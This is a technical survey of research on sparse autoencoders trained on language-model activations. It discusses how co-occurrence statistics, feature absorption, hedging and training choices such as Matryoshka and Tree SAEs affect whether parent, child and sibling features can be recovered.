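Nearly all the links from a single sample are noise, but tens of thousands of links repeat too consistently to be noise. Many of the most stable ones connect grammatical latents, such as those for possessive pronouns or negations. The 57,047 links are about one in 150,000 of all possible pairs, but the share of pairs that depend on each other may differ because the shortlist removes most pairs before the regression. The post doesn't report how often the linked latents fire together, so lift again can't be calculated.

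Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, took a different approach, borrowed from physics and neuroscience. They trained SAEs with 32,768 and 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. They recorded only whether each latent was on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and modelled the joint distribution as a pairwise Ising model:

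p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_(i<j) J_ij sᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The fields hᵢ account for firing rates and the couplings J_ij for direct dependence. If J_ij is zero, latents i and j are independent given the states of all the other latents. 4J_ij is the logarithm of their odds ratio with all the other latents held fixed. Two latents that each fire on 0.2% of tokens with a lift of 20, and are independent of all the others, would have a coupling of about 0.77.

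The running example shows how coupling differs from lift. If the children fired independently of each other whenever their parent was on, any two would have a lift of 20 but a coupling of zero, since the parent explains all their co-firing. If the children exclude each other, the coupling is strongly negative, which is easier to detect than a low lift. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, two siblings that fired independently overall would fire together only 2.5 times on average, so an absence of joint firing is weak evidence of exclusion. But among the 5,000 of those tokens where the parent fires, siblings that fired independently given the parent would fire together 50 times on average.

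Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to infer how an SAE represents a curved concept, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Positive couplings throughout a small group of latents suggest that they span the concept's space together, while negative couplings suggest that each latent covers its own part of the curve. On Llama the signs were mixed, and the concepts were spread over many partly redundant latents.

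One test compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional firing rates separated the three concepts more cleanly than the cosine between decoder columns, the correlation of activation sizes, or pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of lift). In the graph for Gemma 2 27B, cosine is also only weakly related to strength of dependence. The match between co-firing and direction in *The Geometry of Concepts* therefore seems to hold more for large groups of latents than for individual pairs.

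A zero coupling indicates conditional independence only if every combination of latents has a nonzero probability of occurring. An SAE that always keeps exactly 64 latents active violates this condition, because the states of all the latents but one determine the state of the last. To search for new groups, Bhalla and colleagues used an SAE that fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, which mostly avoids the problem. They show the couplings as colour maps, without numerical values or joint firing rates.

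The theorems require a bound on how often two features fire together, whatever the reason, so even precise estimates of the couplings would not show whether the theorems apply. Two sibling features with a lift of 20 and a coupling of zero would add the same cross-term to a fourth moment as two directly linked features with the same joint rate.

### Groups of latents that change the model's output

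In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) intervened on groups of latents to test whether co-firing is only a statistical regularity or something the model uses. They used SAEs with 16,384 latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and prompts such as a request for China's capital after three worked examples. For every token, they selected the five most active latents at each layer, then linked latents in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They removed every latent that fires on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and treated each remaining connected group as a component.

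Setting the "China" component to zero and amplifying the "Nigeria" component changed the answer from Beijing to Abuja. Replacing the component for capitals with the one for languages gave "Chinese", and replacing both gave "English". The success rates varied by task:

| Task | Replacing the concept | Replacing the relation | Replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
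| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

These results are good evidence that the groups influence the model's behavior, at least for facts and translations, but weak evidence about dependence between features. The method has no null model, and in a short prompt two latents that fire only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, regardless of how they behave on other text. The links also connect latents in different layers, while the theorems concern features within one activation. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a chain of linked latents may be one feature that persists from layer to layer.

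Deng and colleagues also removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, because these are often too generic to interpret. In the running example, this limit would remove the parent, which fires on 5% of tokens, and keep all five children. The components therefore can't reveal a hierarchy whose parent fires above this limit.

### Latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens

Some latents fire so often that they co-occur with almost every other latent. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an accident of training. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The dense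 latents therefore reflect something in the activations. Some track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, some track its part of speech, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter.

Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE latents can't be negative, so the SAE needs two of them to represent a signal that can be positive or negative. If each fires on 40% of tokens and they never fire together, their phi is −0.67. Counting each latent as a feature would give two strongly dependent features, but the pair represents only one feature with a signed coefficient. That single feature is much closer to what the theorems assume.

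Lift can't exceed 2 for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, or 10 for one that fires on 10%. Sun and colleagues also publish the rates of individual latents, which can be used to calculate limits for particular pairs. One latent for words starting with C fires on 14% of tokens, and another for words starting with "Cu" fires on 0.6%. If the rarer one never fired without the other, their lift would be 7.1 and their normalised overlap 0.21, compared with 0.03 if they were independent. That overlap would be below 1/3, where the fourth moment becomes flat, but the largest mixed moments at higher orders would still be a problem. The published figures don't include whether the two fire together.

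Dense latents can cause problems for dictionary recovery even when their lift is low. A feature that fires on 30% of tokens is also active on 30% of every independent feature's tokens. The recovery theorem of Chen and colleagues requires all such conditional rates to be far below 1/√m, which is 0.8% for 16,384 features. Clustering methods require all features to have similar firing rates. Moment methods can also fail, because two independent features that each fire on 40% of tokens have a normalised overlap of 0.4. If their values are ±1, the peaks of the fourth moment then lie halfway between the two dictionary columns. ICA avoids this problem by subtracting the cross-term, but fourth-order ICA can't find a feature with values of ±1 that fires on exactly a third of tokens, because its fourth cumulant is zero.

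### The missing counts

None of the other studies publishes enough to work out the lift of a single pair:

| Study | Model | Measure | Comparison with chance | Still needed for lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Jaccard index | Co-occurrence above chance | Firing rates of both latents |
| *The Geometry of Concepts* | Gemma 2 2B | Phi and four others, by block | Random directions or groupings | Counts by token |
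| *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* | Gemma 2 27B | Regression links | Shuffled activations | Joint and individual firing rates |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Ising couplings | Zero coupling | Joint and individual firing rates |
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Correlation within a prompt | None | Co-firing in one layer over a large corpus |

The counts would not be hard to produce. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. With 59 latents active per token, two average latents would fire together by chance 13 times in a million tokens, so ten million tokens would be enough to estimate most lifts above 1 and to detect most exclusion between latents of average frequency. Wider SAEs need more data because chance joint firings are rarer. In the SAE on Gemma 2 27B, with 134 of about 131,000 latents active per token, two average latents would fire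 together by chance only once in a million tokens.

### Training can hide dependence or create it

Even complete co-occurrence counts would describe latents, not features. SAE training rewards solutions with few active latents, so when two features often occur together, it favors one latent for the combination over two separate ones. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes the worry that SAEs therefore learn common combinations instead of the true features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) makes the related point that SAEs that reconstruct accurately with few active latents often fail to give each latent a single meaning.

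This can make dependent features look independent. Suppose two features each fire on 0.2% of tokens with a lift of 20, so that they fire together on 0.008%. The SAE has a latent for each feature and a third for their combination, which fires in place of the other two on 95% of the tokens where both features occur. The two single latents then fire together on only 0.0004% of tokens, and their lift is 1.1. Absorption can reduce the measured lift further, to 0.

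An SAE can also make independent features look dependent. In an experiment in *Broken Latents*, an SAE with eight latents was trained on four features that fired independently, each on 20% of samples. One latent fired when two of the features occurred together, and the separate latents for those two features then stayed off. Those separate latents each fired on 16% of samples and never together, though independent latents with those rates would have fired together on 2.6%. An SAE with tied weights, where the encoder and decoder use the same directions, learned the four features correctly from the same data. In the comments, Clarke and one of the post's writers discuss comparing tied and untied SAEs on real models to find features that truly co-occur.

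Splitting one curved feature among several latents also creates dependence between them. Suppose a circular feature is active on 1% of tokens, with its angle spread evenly, and ten latents cover the circle. Each latent responds to a fifth of the circle, so two are active at every angle. Each then fires on 0.2% of tokens. Neighbours fire together on 0.1%, which is a lift of 250 and a normalised overlap of 0.5, while latents further apart never fire together. In an artificial dataset, Bhalla and colleagues mixed 48 curved and flat shapes, choosing four at random for each sample. No two shapes co-occurred more often than by chance, but the couplings between latents still formed clear blocks, one for each shape.

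The theorems still don't apply if the circle is treated as two ordinary features. The two coordinates of a point on the circle are nearly always active together, and their fourth-order cross-term is exactly a third of each coordinate's own fourth moment. At that value the fourth moment is the same in every direction, so there is no distinct pair of columns to recover. It is often hard to tell whether a given group of latents in a language model comes from one feature with several dimensions or from several correlated features with one dimension each. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* raises this problem for groups of latents with similar meanings.

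The lift between two features can therefore be lower than a high lift between their latents, or higher than a latent lift near 1. Some SAEs also fix the number of active latents, but this is a smaller concern. With 64 of 32,768 latents active, it would lower the lift of an otherwise independent pair only to about 0.98.

### Different seeds give different latents

The counts also depend on the choice of SAE. To compare SAEs trained with different random seeds, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The share of latents that met this standard was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama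 3 8B.

A pair of latents appears in both SAEs, which were trained with different seeds, only if both latents do. If each latent were shared independently of the others, 18% of pairs on Pythia and 9% on Llama would appear in both. The remaining pairs in a co-occurrence table might not appear in another training run, although many of the unshared latents are easy to interpret.

The overlap between seeds fell as the number of latents and the number active per token increased, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on summed activations had more overlap between seeds than those that keep the k largest activations. Latents with a counterpart in all eight other SAEs tended to be the most frequent, though some frequent latents had no counterpart in any of them. Researchers who kept only the shared latents would therefore tend to lose the rare ones, which can have the highest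 lifts.

Directions could differ between seeds while firing patterns agree. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares firing patterns, counting a latent as novel if its Jaccard index with every latent in the reference set is below 0.1. The results imply that roughly 68% of the latents in an ordinary SAE are novel relative to another ordinary SAE with a different seed. This figure overstates the disagreement, because two rare latents can easily fall below 0.1 by chance, but it doesn't suggest that firing patterns are much more stable than directions.

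The latents an SAE learns also depend on its width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one.

Groups of latents may be more stable across SAEs than individual latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE trained on the same layer of Llama and found little agreement between individual latents on random text. When they compared only the activations for one curved concept, such as colour, they found close agreement between the SAEs. SAEs can differ in how many latents cover the concept, and in which of those latents fire together, even when the latents jointly represent the same shape.

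## Parent and child features in language models, and absorption in trained autoencoders

The earliest evidence that language models contain parent and child features comes from comparing SAEs of different widths. Co-occurrence counts of latents can't provide this evidence, because absorption hides the pairs that would reveal a hierarchy.

### Splitting across widths

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes an early example of feature splitting, in which a latent for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. All three fire only on base64 text, so they look like children of a "base64" parent.

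The same paper studied splitting by moving latents between eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one tended to improve the narrower SAE's reconstruction if they had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent already there. Adding the other latents tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Replacing the similar latents in the narrower SAE with these, on average, improved reconstruction and reduced the number of latents active per token.

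Some of the exchanged latents resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, which suggests that wider SAEs also combine features. Suppose a model has three colour features and three shape features, and colour is independent of shape. A narrow SAE can learn six latents and use two per input. A wider one can learn nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", and use only one per input. The "blue square" latent then fires only when the narrow SAE's "blue" latent does, as a child fires only with its parent, even though the colour and shape features have no hierarchy. The paper found signs of such combinations by training further SAEs on the decoder columns of existing ones. For example, a latent for Einstein split into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

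Splitting therefore can't establish that the model's own features form a hierarchy. To establish that, researchers need a parent feature whose presence they can check without an SAE.

### The first-letter study

Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, where the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word to complete in the same way. They recorded the activation at the new word's token and, for each letter, trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) to predict from that activation whether the word starts with that letter. They trained the probes on 80% of the data and ran all the tests on the other 20%. A probe that works on words it was not trained on must rely on something shared by many words with the same first letter, as a parent feature would be.

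The researchers then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, one or two latents were clearly closest to the probe's direction, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they detected more words but also fired on words that start with other letters.

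The "starts with S" case shows a more specific failure than poor classification. In the layer 3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

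Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation. This is what full absorption would produce. When the child's column changes from A_c to A_c + tA_p, the parent's coefficient falls to zero at t = x_p/x_c, which is about 0.2 here. The ratio of the two cosines also gives a t of about 0.2, if the probe overlaps with latent 1085 only through the parent's direction. A strongly firing child can therefore absorb its parent completely while its column tilts only slightly.

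To find out which latents the model relies on, the researchers set each one to zero in turn. They scored the model by the logit (the raw output score) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 changed this score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect.

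The second test is the best evidence that the model has a parent feature. The part of latent 1085 that affects spelling is the part it shares with other S-words. If the model had spelled "short" using a direction specific to that word, removing a direction learned from many S-words would have made little difference.

Absorption may also explain the uneven results of another experiment. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true first letter to zero and switching on the latent for a random other letter. In layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs produced a substantial change on average, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. If another latent has absorbed the first letter, the main latent is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

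### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues built a metric from this case. They first find all the latents that jointly represent a letter, to avoid mistaking ordinary splitting for absorption. In one layer 0 SAE, for example, separate latents detect upper-case and lower-case L. They train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and accept another latent only if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03.

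Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. For each word, they estimate the effect of removing each active latent. They count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words starting with the letter that the probe classifies correctly.

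The cosine threshold is lenient. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.021, so about one random latent in nine would pass. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold mainly as a quick filter before the ablation test, which does most of the filtering. Latent 1085's cosine of 0.12 is nearly six standard deviations from zero.

Absorption rates rose as SAEs became wider and as fewer latents were active per token. They varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed some absorption. The researchers also found it in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, whether they penalized summed activations or fixed the number of active latents. One would expect this consistency if absorption lowers the training loss, as they proved it does in a simple case.

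The metric probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the parent's latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, introduced a version that works at every layer and includes both kinds of missed case.

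### Finding hierarchies inside one SAE

Spelling is a narrow subject, and researchers would like to find hierarchies without labeling the parent first. One way is to search an SAE for latents that fire only when another latent does. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, measure this with activation coverage, the share of the child's tokens on which the parent also fires, or P(parent given child). A pair qualifies if its coverage exceeds a threshold. A fully absorbed pair has a coverage of zero, so the search can find only the hierarchies that the SAE has not absorbed.

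High coverage can also link latents with unrelated meanings. In one SAE for GPT-2 Small, latent 3098 fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning, but has perfect coverage of many rarer latents. Another latent, 1343, fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its apparent children include two latents for more specific times and one for political words such as "Republican", on which latent 1343 fires only weakly.

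Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the child's true concept. The score of a pair is

S = min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the decoder columns of child and parent. The score is high only if both columns point towards the concept. In their main comparison, a pair passes if both columns are among the five in the SAE that are best aligned with the probe. The political latent scores much lower with latent 1343 than the two time latents do.

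The reconstruction condition is not enough by itself either. One of the time latents fires on "Monday", and its probe aligns better with a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than with latent 1343. Coverage is needed to reject the prefix latent as a parent.

Only coverage matters for the recovery theorems, however, so a feature that fired like latent 3098 would break their assumptions about supports in the same way as a meaningful parent.

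### Families of nouns

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of meaning in SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, and measured how well the SAE's decoder columns matched each family's parent and how well they matched its children. Their theory predicts how the difference between the two should vary across families. On families they had not used to develop the measure, the difference followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. They did not get these correlations when they replaced the true children with children from other families.

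This is good evidence that the SAEs reflect real noun families, but not that the parent has its own feature. When Zhang and colleagues added directions to the activations at layer 6, parent and child directions had the same median effect on the model's preference for the parent category. They attribute the effect to the family's whole subspace. The first-letter study goes further by showing that one shared direction accounts for the effect on "short".

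Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the opposite process, in which a parent's latent replaces those of its children. In their model, each child's column is v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction and rᵢ is unique to the child. If k children are active and each active latent costs λ, representing every child costs λk. Using only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, which is cheaper when

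λ > α²k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and infinite for one. So if siblings never occur together, keeping the children's latents is always better than replacing them with the parent's. This is consistent with the splitting of general latents in wide SAEs.

### Matryoshka and Tree SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the latents and require several initial groups of them to reconstruct the activation without the rest. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these groups contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536 latents. The reconstruction loss is the sum over the five group sizes:

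L = Σₘ ‖a − (latents 1 to m, decoded) − b_dec‖²

Suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is not. If the columns are perpendicular and both features have the value 1, then under full absorption the first group reconstructs neither A_p nor A_c on the child's tokens, and its error is 2. If the parent's latent fires, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every group that contains the parent's latent but not the child's, whereas in an ordinary SAE it adds nothing. A child's latent that enters in the same group as its parent's can still absorb the parent without adding to the loss.

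In practice the difference is large. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary ones that have the same number of latents and also average 40 active latents per token:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer than for ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was slightly worse. But when more latents were active, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions affected its predictions about as much as with ordinary SAEs.

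Bussmann and colleagues also give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for the two names and a general latent that still fired on both.

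Karvonen and colleagues compared over 200 SAEs of seven types and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but reconstructed less accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar trade-off on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction.

Less absorption doesn't guarantee the correct direction for the parent. In the running example, suppose the first group has one latent for the whole family. The direction that minimises this group's error is about 13° from the parent's column, tilted towards the five children, because the latent also has to represent them. The larger groups may correct some of this tilt, since they contain the children's own latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training also does not ensure that the same useful features reappear across runs or levels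 of sparsity.

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. In their Tree SAE, most latents have an assigned parent, and a child's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is inactive. An assigned child therefore can't absorb its parent completely, because the child can only be active when the parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels of the tree must also reconstruct the model's activation on their own.

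On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed better. They also contained many more pairs that satisfied both activation coverage and the reconstruction condition. Their main drawback is that many latents never fire. A child latent with an unsuitable parent gets little training, so the training procedure periodically moves dead children to other parents. Without this step, 8% of the latents at the third level stayed dead in one run. The design also suits only strict hierarchies. If a child feature sometimes occurs without its parent, the child's latent cannot represent it in those cases unless the parent's latent fires when the parent feature is absent.

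The same experiments included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than ordinary SAEs. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not reliably show that an SAE has kept parent and child features separate.

### How reliable are the absorption rates?

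First letters form an unusually clean hierarchy. Every word has exactly one first letter, the labels contain no errors, and many of the children are common words with their own tokens. Categories of meaning have less definite boundaries, and their absorption rates could be quite different. The "Lily" example shows that absorption also occurs in categories of meaning, but the rates of 0.05 and 0.49 apply only to spelling.

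The metric also depends on the probe. If the probe misses a word, the metric can't count an absorption there, even if the model represents the letter in some other way. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses, and the ablation test in the original metric guards against this. Chanin and colleagues also describe a version without ablation, which measures how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. It is faster and works at every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

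*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's tests but left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one particular failure and does not measure overall quality. The audit provides no direct evidence for or against the absorption metric.

The audit does weaken some of the other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues reported that these SAEs did much better on two tests of whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. Chanin found that scores on both tests could fall as an SAE trained for longer. On artificial data, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of the tests. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

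Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap between absorption rates of 0.05 and 0.49. Chanin evaluated four public SAEs repeatedly with different random seeds, and no test had a standard deviation above 0.06. But small differences between similar designs are harder to trust. When he compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained with three seeds, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. If the absorption metric is similarly noisy, a single training run could not show whether Tree or Matryoshka SAEs absorb less.

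### Strictness and exclusion in the supports

Absorption rates of this size would badly distort co-occurrence counts. In the running example, half of the parent's tokens have a child. Suppose the absorption rate is the share of the parent's tokens on which its latent is silent, and that this happens only when a child is present:

| Absorption rate | Parent latent's firing rate | Share of child's tokens where parent latent fires | Measured lift |
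|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 4.75% | 90% | 19 |
| 0.49 | 2.55% | 2% | 0.8 |

A strict parent and child would look almost independent at the ordinary SAE's rate. The measured lift is close to the true one at the Matryoshka SAE's rate, so Matryoshka SAEs would be better for counting how often parents and children occur together.

The spelling hierarchy is strict by definition. Whether hierarchies of meaning are equally strict is unknown, and finding absorption doesn't show whether they are. Chanin and colleagues observed partial absorption in a toy model where the child fired without its parent 5% of the time. When features have unit values, sparsity can favour full absorption even if such exceptions are much more common. Widespread absorption therefore suggests that children usually occur with their parents, but not that they always do.

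Siblings also exclude each other by definition in the spelling example, because only one token occupies each position and the current word cannot be both "short" and "snake". For other hierarchies, the most direct figure is from Cao and colleagues, who report that children of the same parent in a Tree SAE fire together less than 3% of the time on average. They take this as a sign that siblings cover different cases.

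Whether 3% is low depends on the comparison. In their sparsest two-level SAE, about 6 of 18,432 child latents are active per token, so an average child fires on 0.03% of tokens. If the figure means that a given sibling is active on 3% of a child's tokens, the lift would be about 90. But in the running example, siblings would share 10% of their tokens if they fired independently whenever their parent was on, and 3% would then indicate partial exclusion. Telling these cases apart requires the firing rates of each parent and its children. The SAE's design may also lower the figure, because it limits how many child latents can be active on each token, so one can displace another.

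Zhang and colleagues studied several active siblings at once in the noun families by combining stored activations for individual words, so their results do not show how often siblings occur together in ordinary text either.

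## Experiments in which the true features are known

Absorption rates measured on language models can't show how much of SAEs' failure comes from dependence between features, because the models' true features are unknown. Researchers have therefore built artificial activations from features they chose and checked whether SAEs recover them. In the smallest tests, an SAE's success depends only on whether the features are independent, but in larger ones most SAEs fail even with independent features.

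### Four features in 50 dimensions

Chanin and colleagues gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature had a value of 1 whenever it fired. One fired on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

They then let one of the rarer features (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, while keeping the child's rate at 5%. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent produced the sum of both directions. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent. Only which features fired together changed between the runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption, and a lift of 4 was enough to produce it.

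A milder version appears when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another run, the child fired without its parent 5% of the time:

| Features present | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.95 |

These values match a child's column of A_c + tA_p, scaled to unit length, with t of about 0.32. The SAE has moved about a third of the parent into the child's latent. The tradeoff is a squared error of about 0.09 on the few samples where the child is active without its parent.

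Absorption also occurred in an SAE that has no penalty on summed activations and keeps an average of two latents per sample. The parent fired on 40% of samples, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all samples. Giving each true feature its own latent would require an average of 2.14 active latents per sample, slightly above the limit of two, while full absorption requires only 1.90. The tight limit may have contributed to the absorption in this run.

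Absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ, so some of the same researchers later tested tied SAEs, which use the same directions for both. Tied SAEs recovered the parent and child exactly, even with more latents than features, but they could fail when there were too few latents. With 20 features and five latents, a tied SAE recovered the five features that contributed most to the activations when all the features were independent. When two of those five became children of a feature that had no latent, their latents took on part of the parent's direction. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B also showed signs of such mixing.

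### Pairs of exclusive features

An SAE can also fail to recover the true features when sibling features never occur together. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, each sample has exactly one of two colours and exactly one of two shapes, chosen independently. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one line and the shapes at opposite ends of another. SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned the four combinations, such as "red triangle", instead of the individual colours and shapes.

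The penalty on summed activations explains this result. Suppose the sizes of the two active features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Latents for the true features then have an average summed activation of 1. Latents along the four diagonals, which represent the combinations, reconstruct the same activations with an average sum of 0.94. If the two sizes are always equal, the sum is 29% lower with the diagonal latents than with the true-feature latents.

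In a further test, 75% of the samples contained only one feature. More SAEs then found the true features, but many still did not. The average penalty was lower for the true features (0.63) than for the diagonal combinations (0.77), so with a small penalty coefficient, an SAE that still learned the combinations had settled on a worse solution than the true features. SAEs can therefore make the same error because of the objective in one dataset and because of the training in another.

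### Hedging

Absorption needs a hierarchy or something close to it, but an SAE with too few latents can fail under any correlation between features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this in *Feature Hedging* (2025) with two perpendicular features and a single latent. They call the failure hedging because the latent mixes in part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

The size of the mixture is easy to estimate. Suppose the latent fires with a value of 1 exactly when feature 1 does. The decoder column with the smallest squared error is then the average activation when feature 1 is on, minus the average when it is off:

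A₁ + [P(2 given 1) − P(2 given not 1)] A₂

The bracket is zero only if the features are independent. Feature 1 fired on 25% of samples in each of the four tests:

| Relation | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted share of A₂ | Result with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Strict hierarchy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter of A₂ mixed in |
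| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some of A₂ mixed in, unless the penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Some of A₂ subtracted |

The correlations are weak. The positive one has a lift of 1.6 and a phi coefficient of 0.13. In the independent case, the decoder's bias included 0.2 of A₂, the average contribution of the missing feature.

Raising the sparsity penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the hedging only when the features were positively correlated. With positive correlation, a latent that contains some of A₂ also fires weakly when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. Hedging adds no extra firing in a strict hierarchy, because feature 2 never occurs alone, or under negative correlation, because the latent contains a negative amount of A₂.

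An SAE with two latents recovered both features exactly under both kinds of soft correlation, even at the low penalty. In this setup, correlation alone is therefore harmless if the SAE is wide enough, but a strict hierarchy leads to hedging in a narrow SAE and absorption in a wide one.

Language-model SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in these SAEs. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder columns moved within the space of the new ones, compared with a random space of the same size. If an old latent had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was largest in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents and much smaller in wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536. When they added a single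 latent in one case, it came to represent style sheets in HTML. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the attribute that web pages use to link style sheets.

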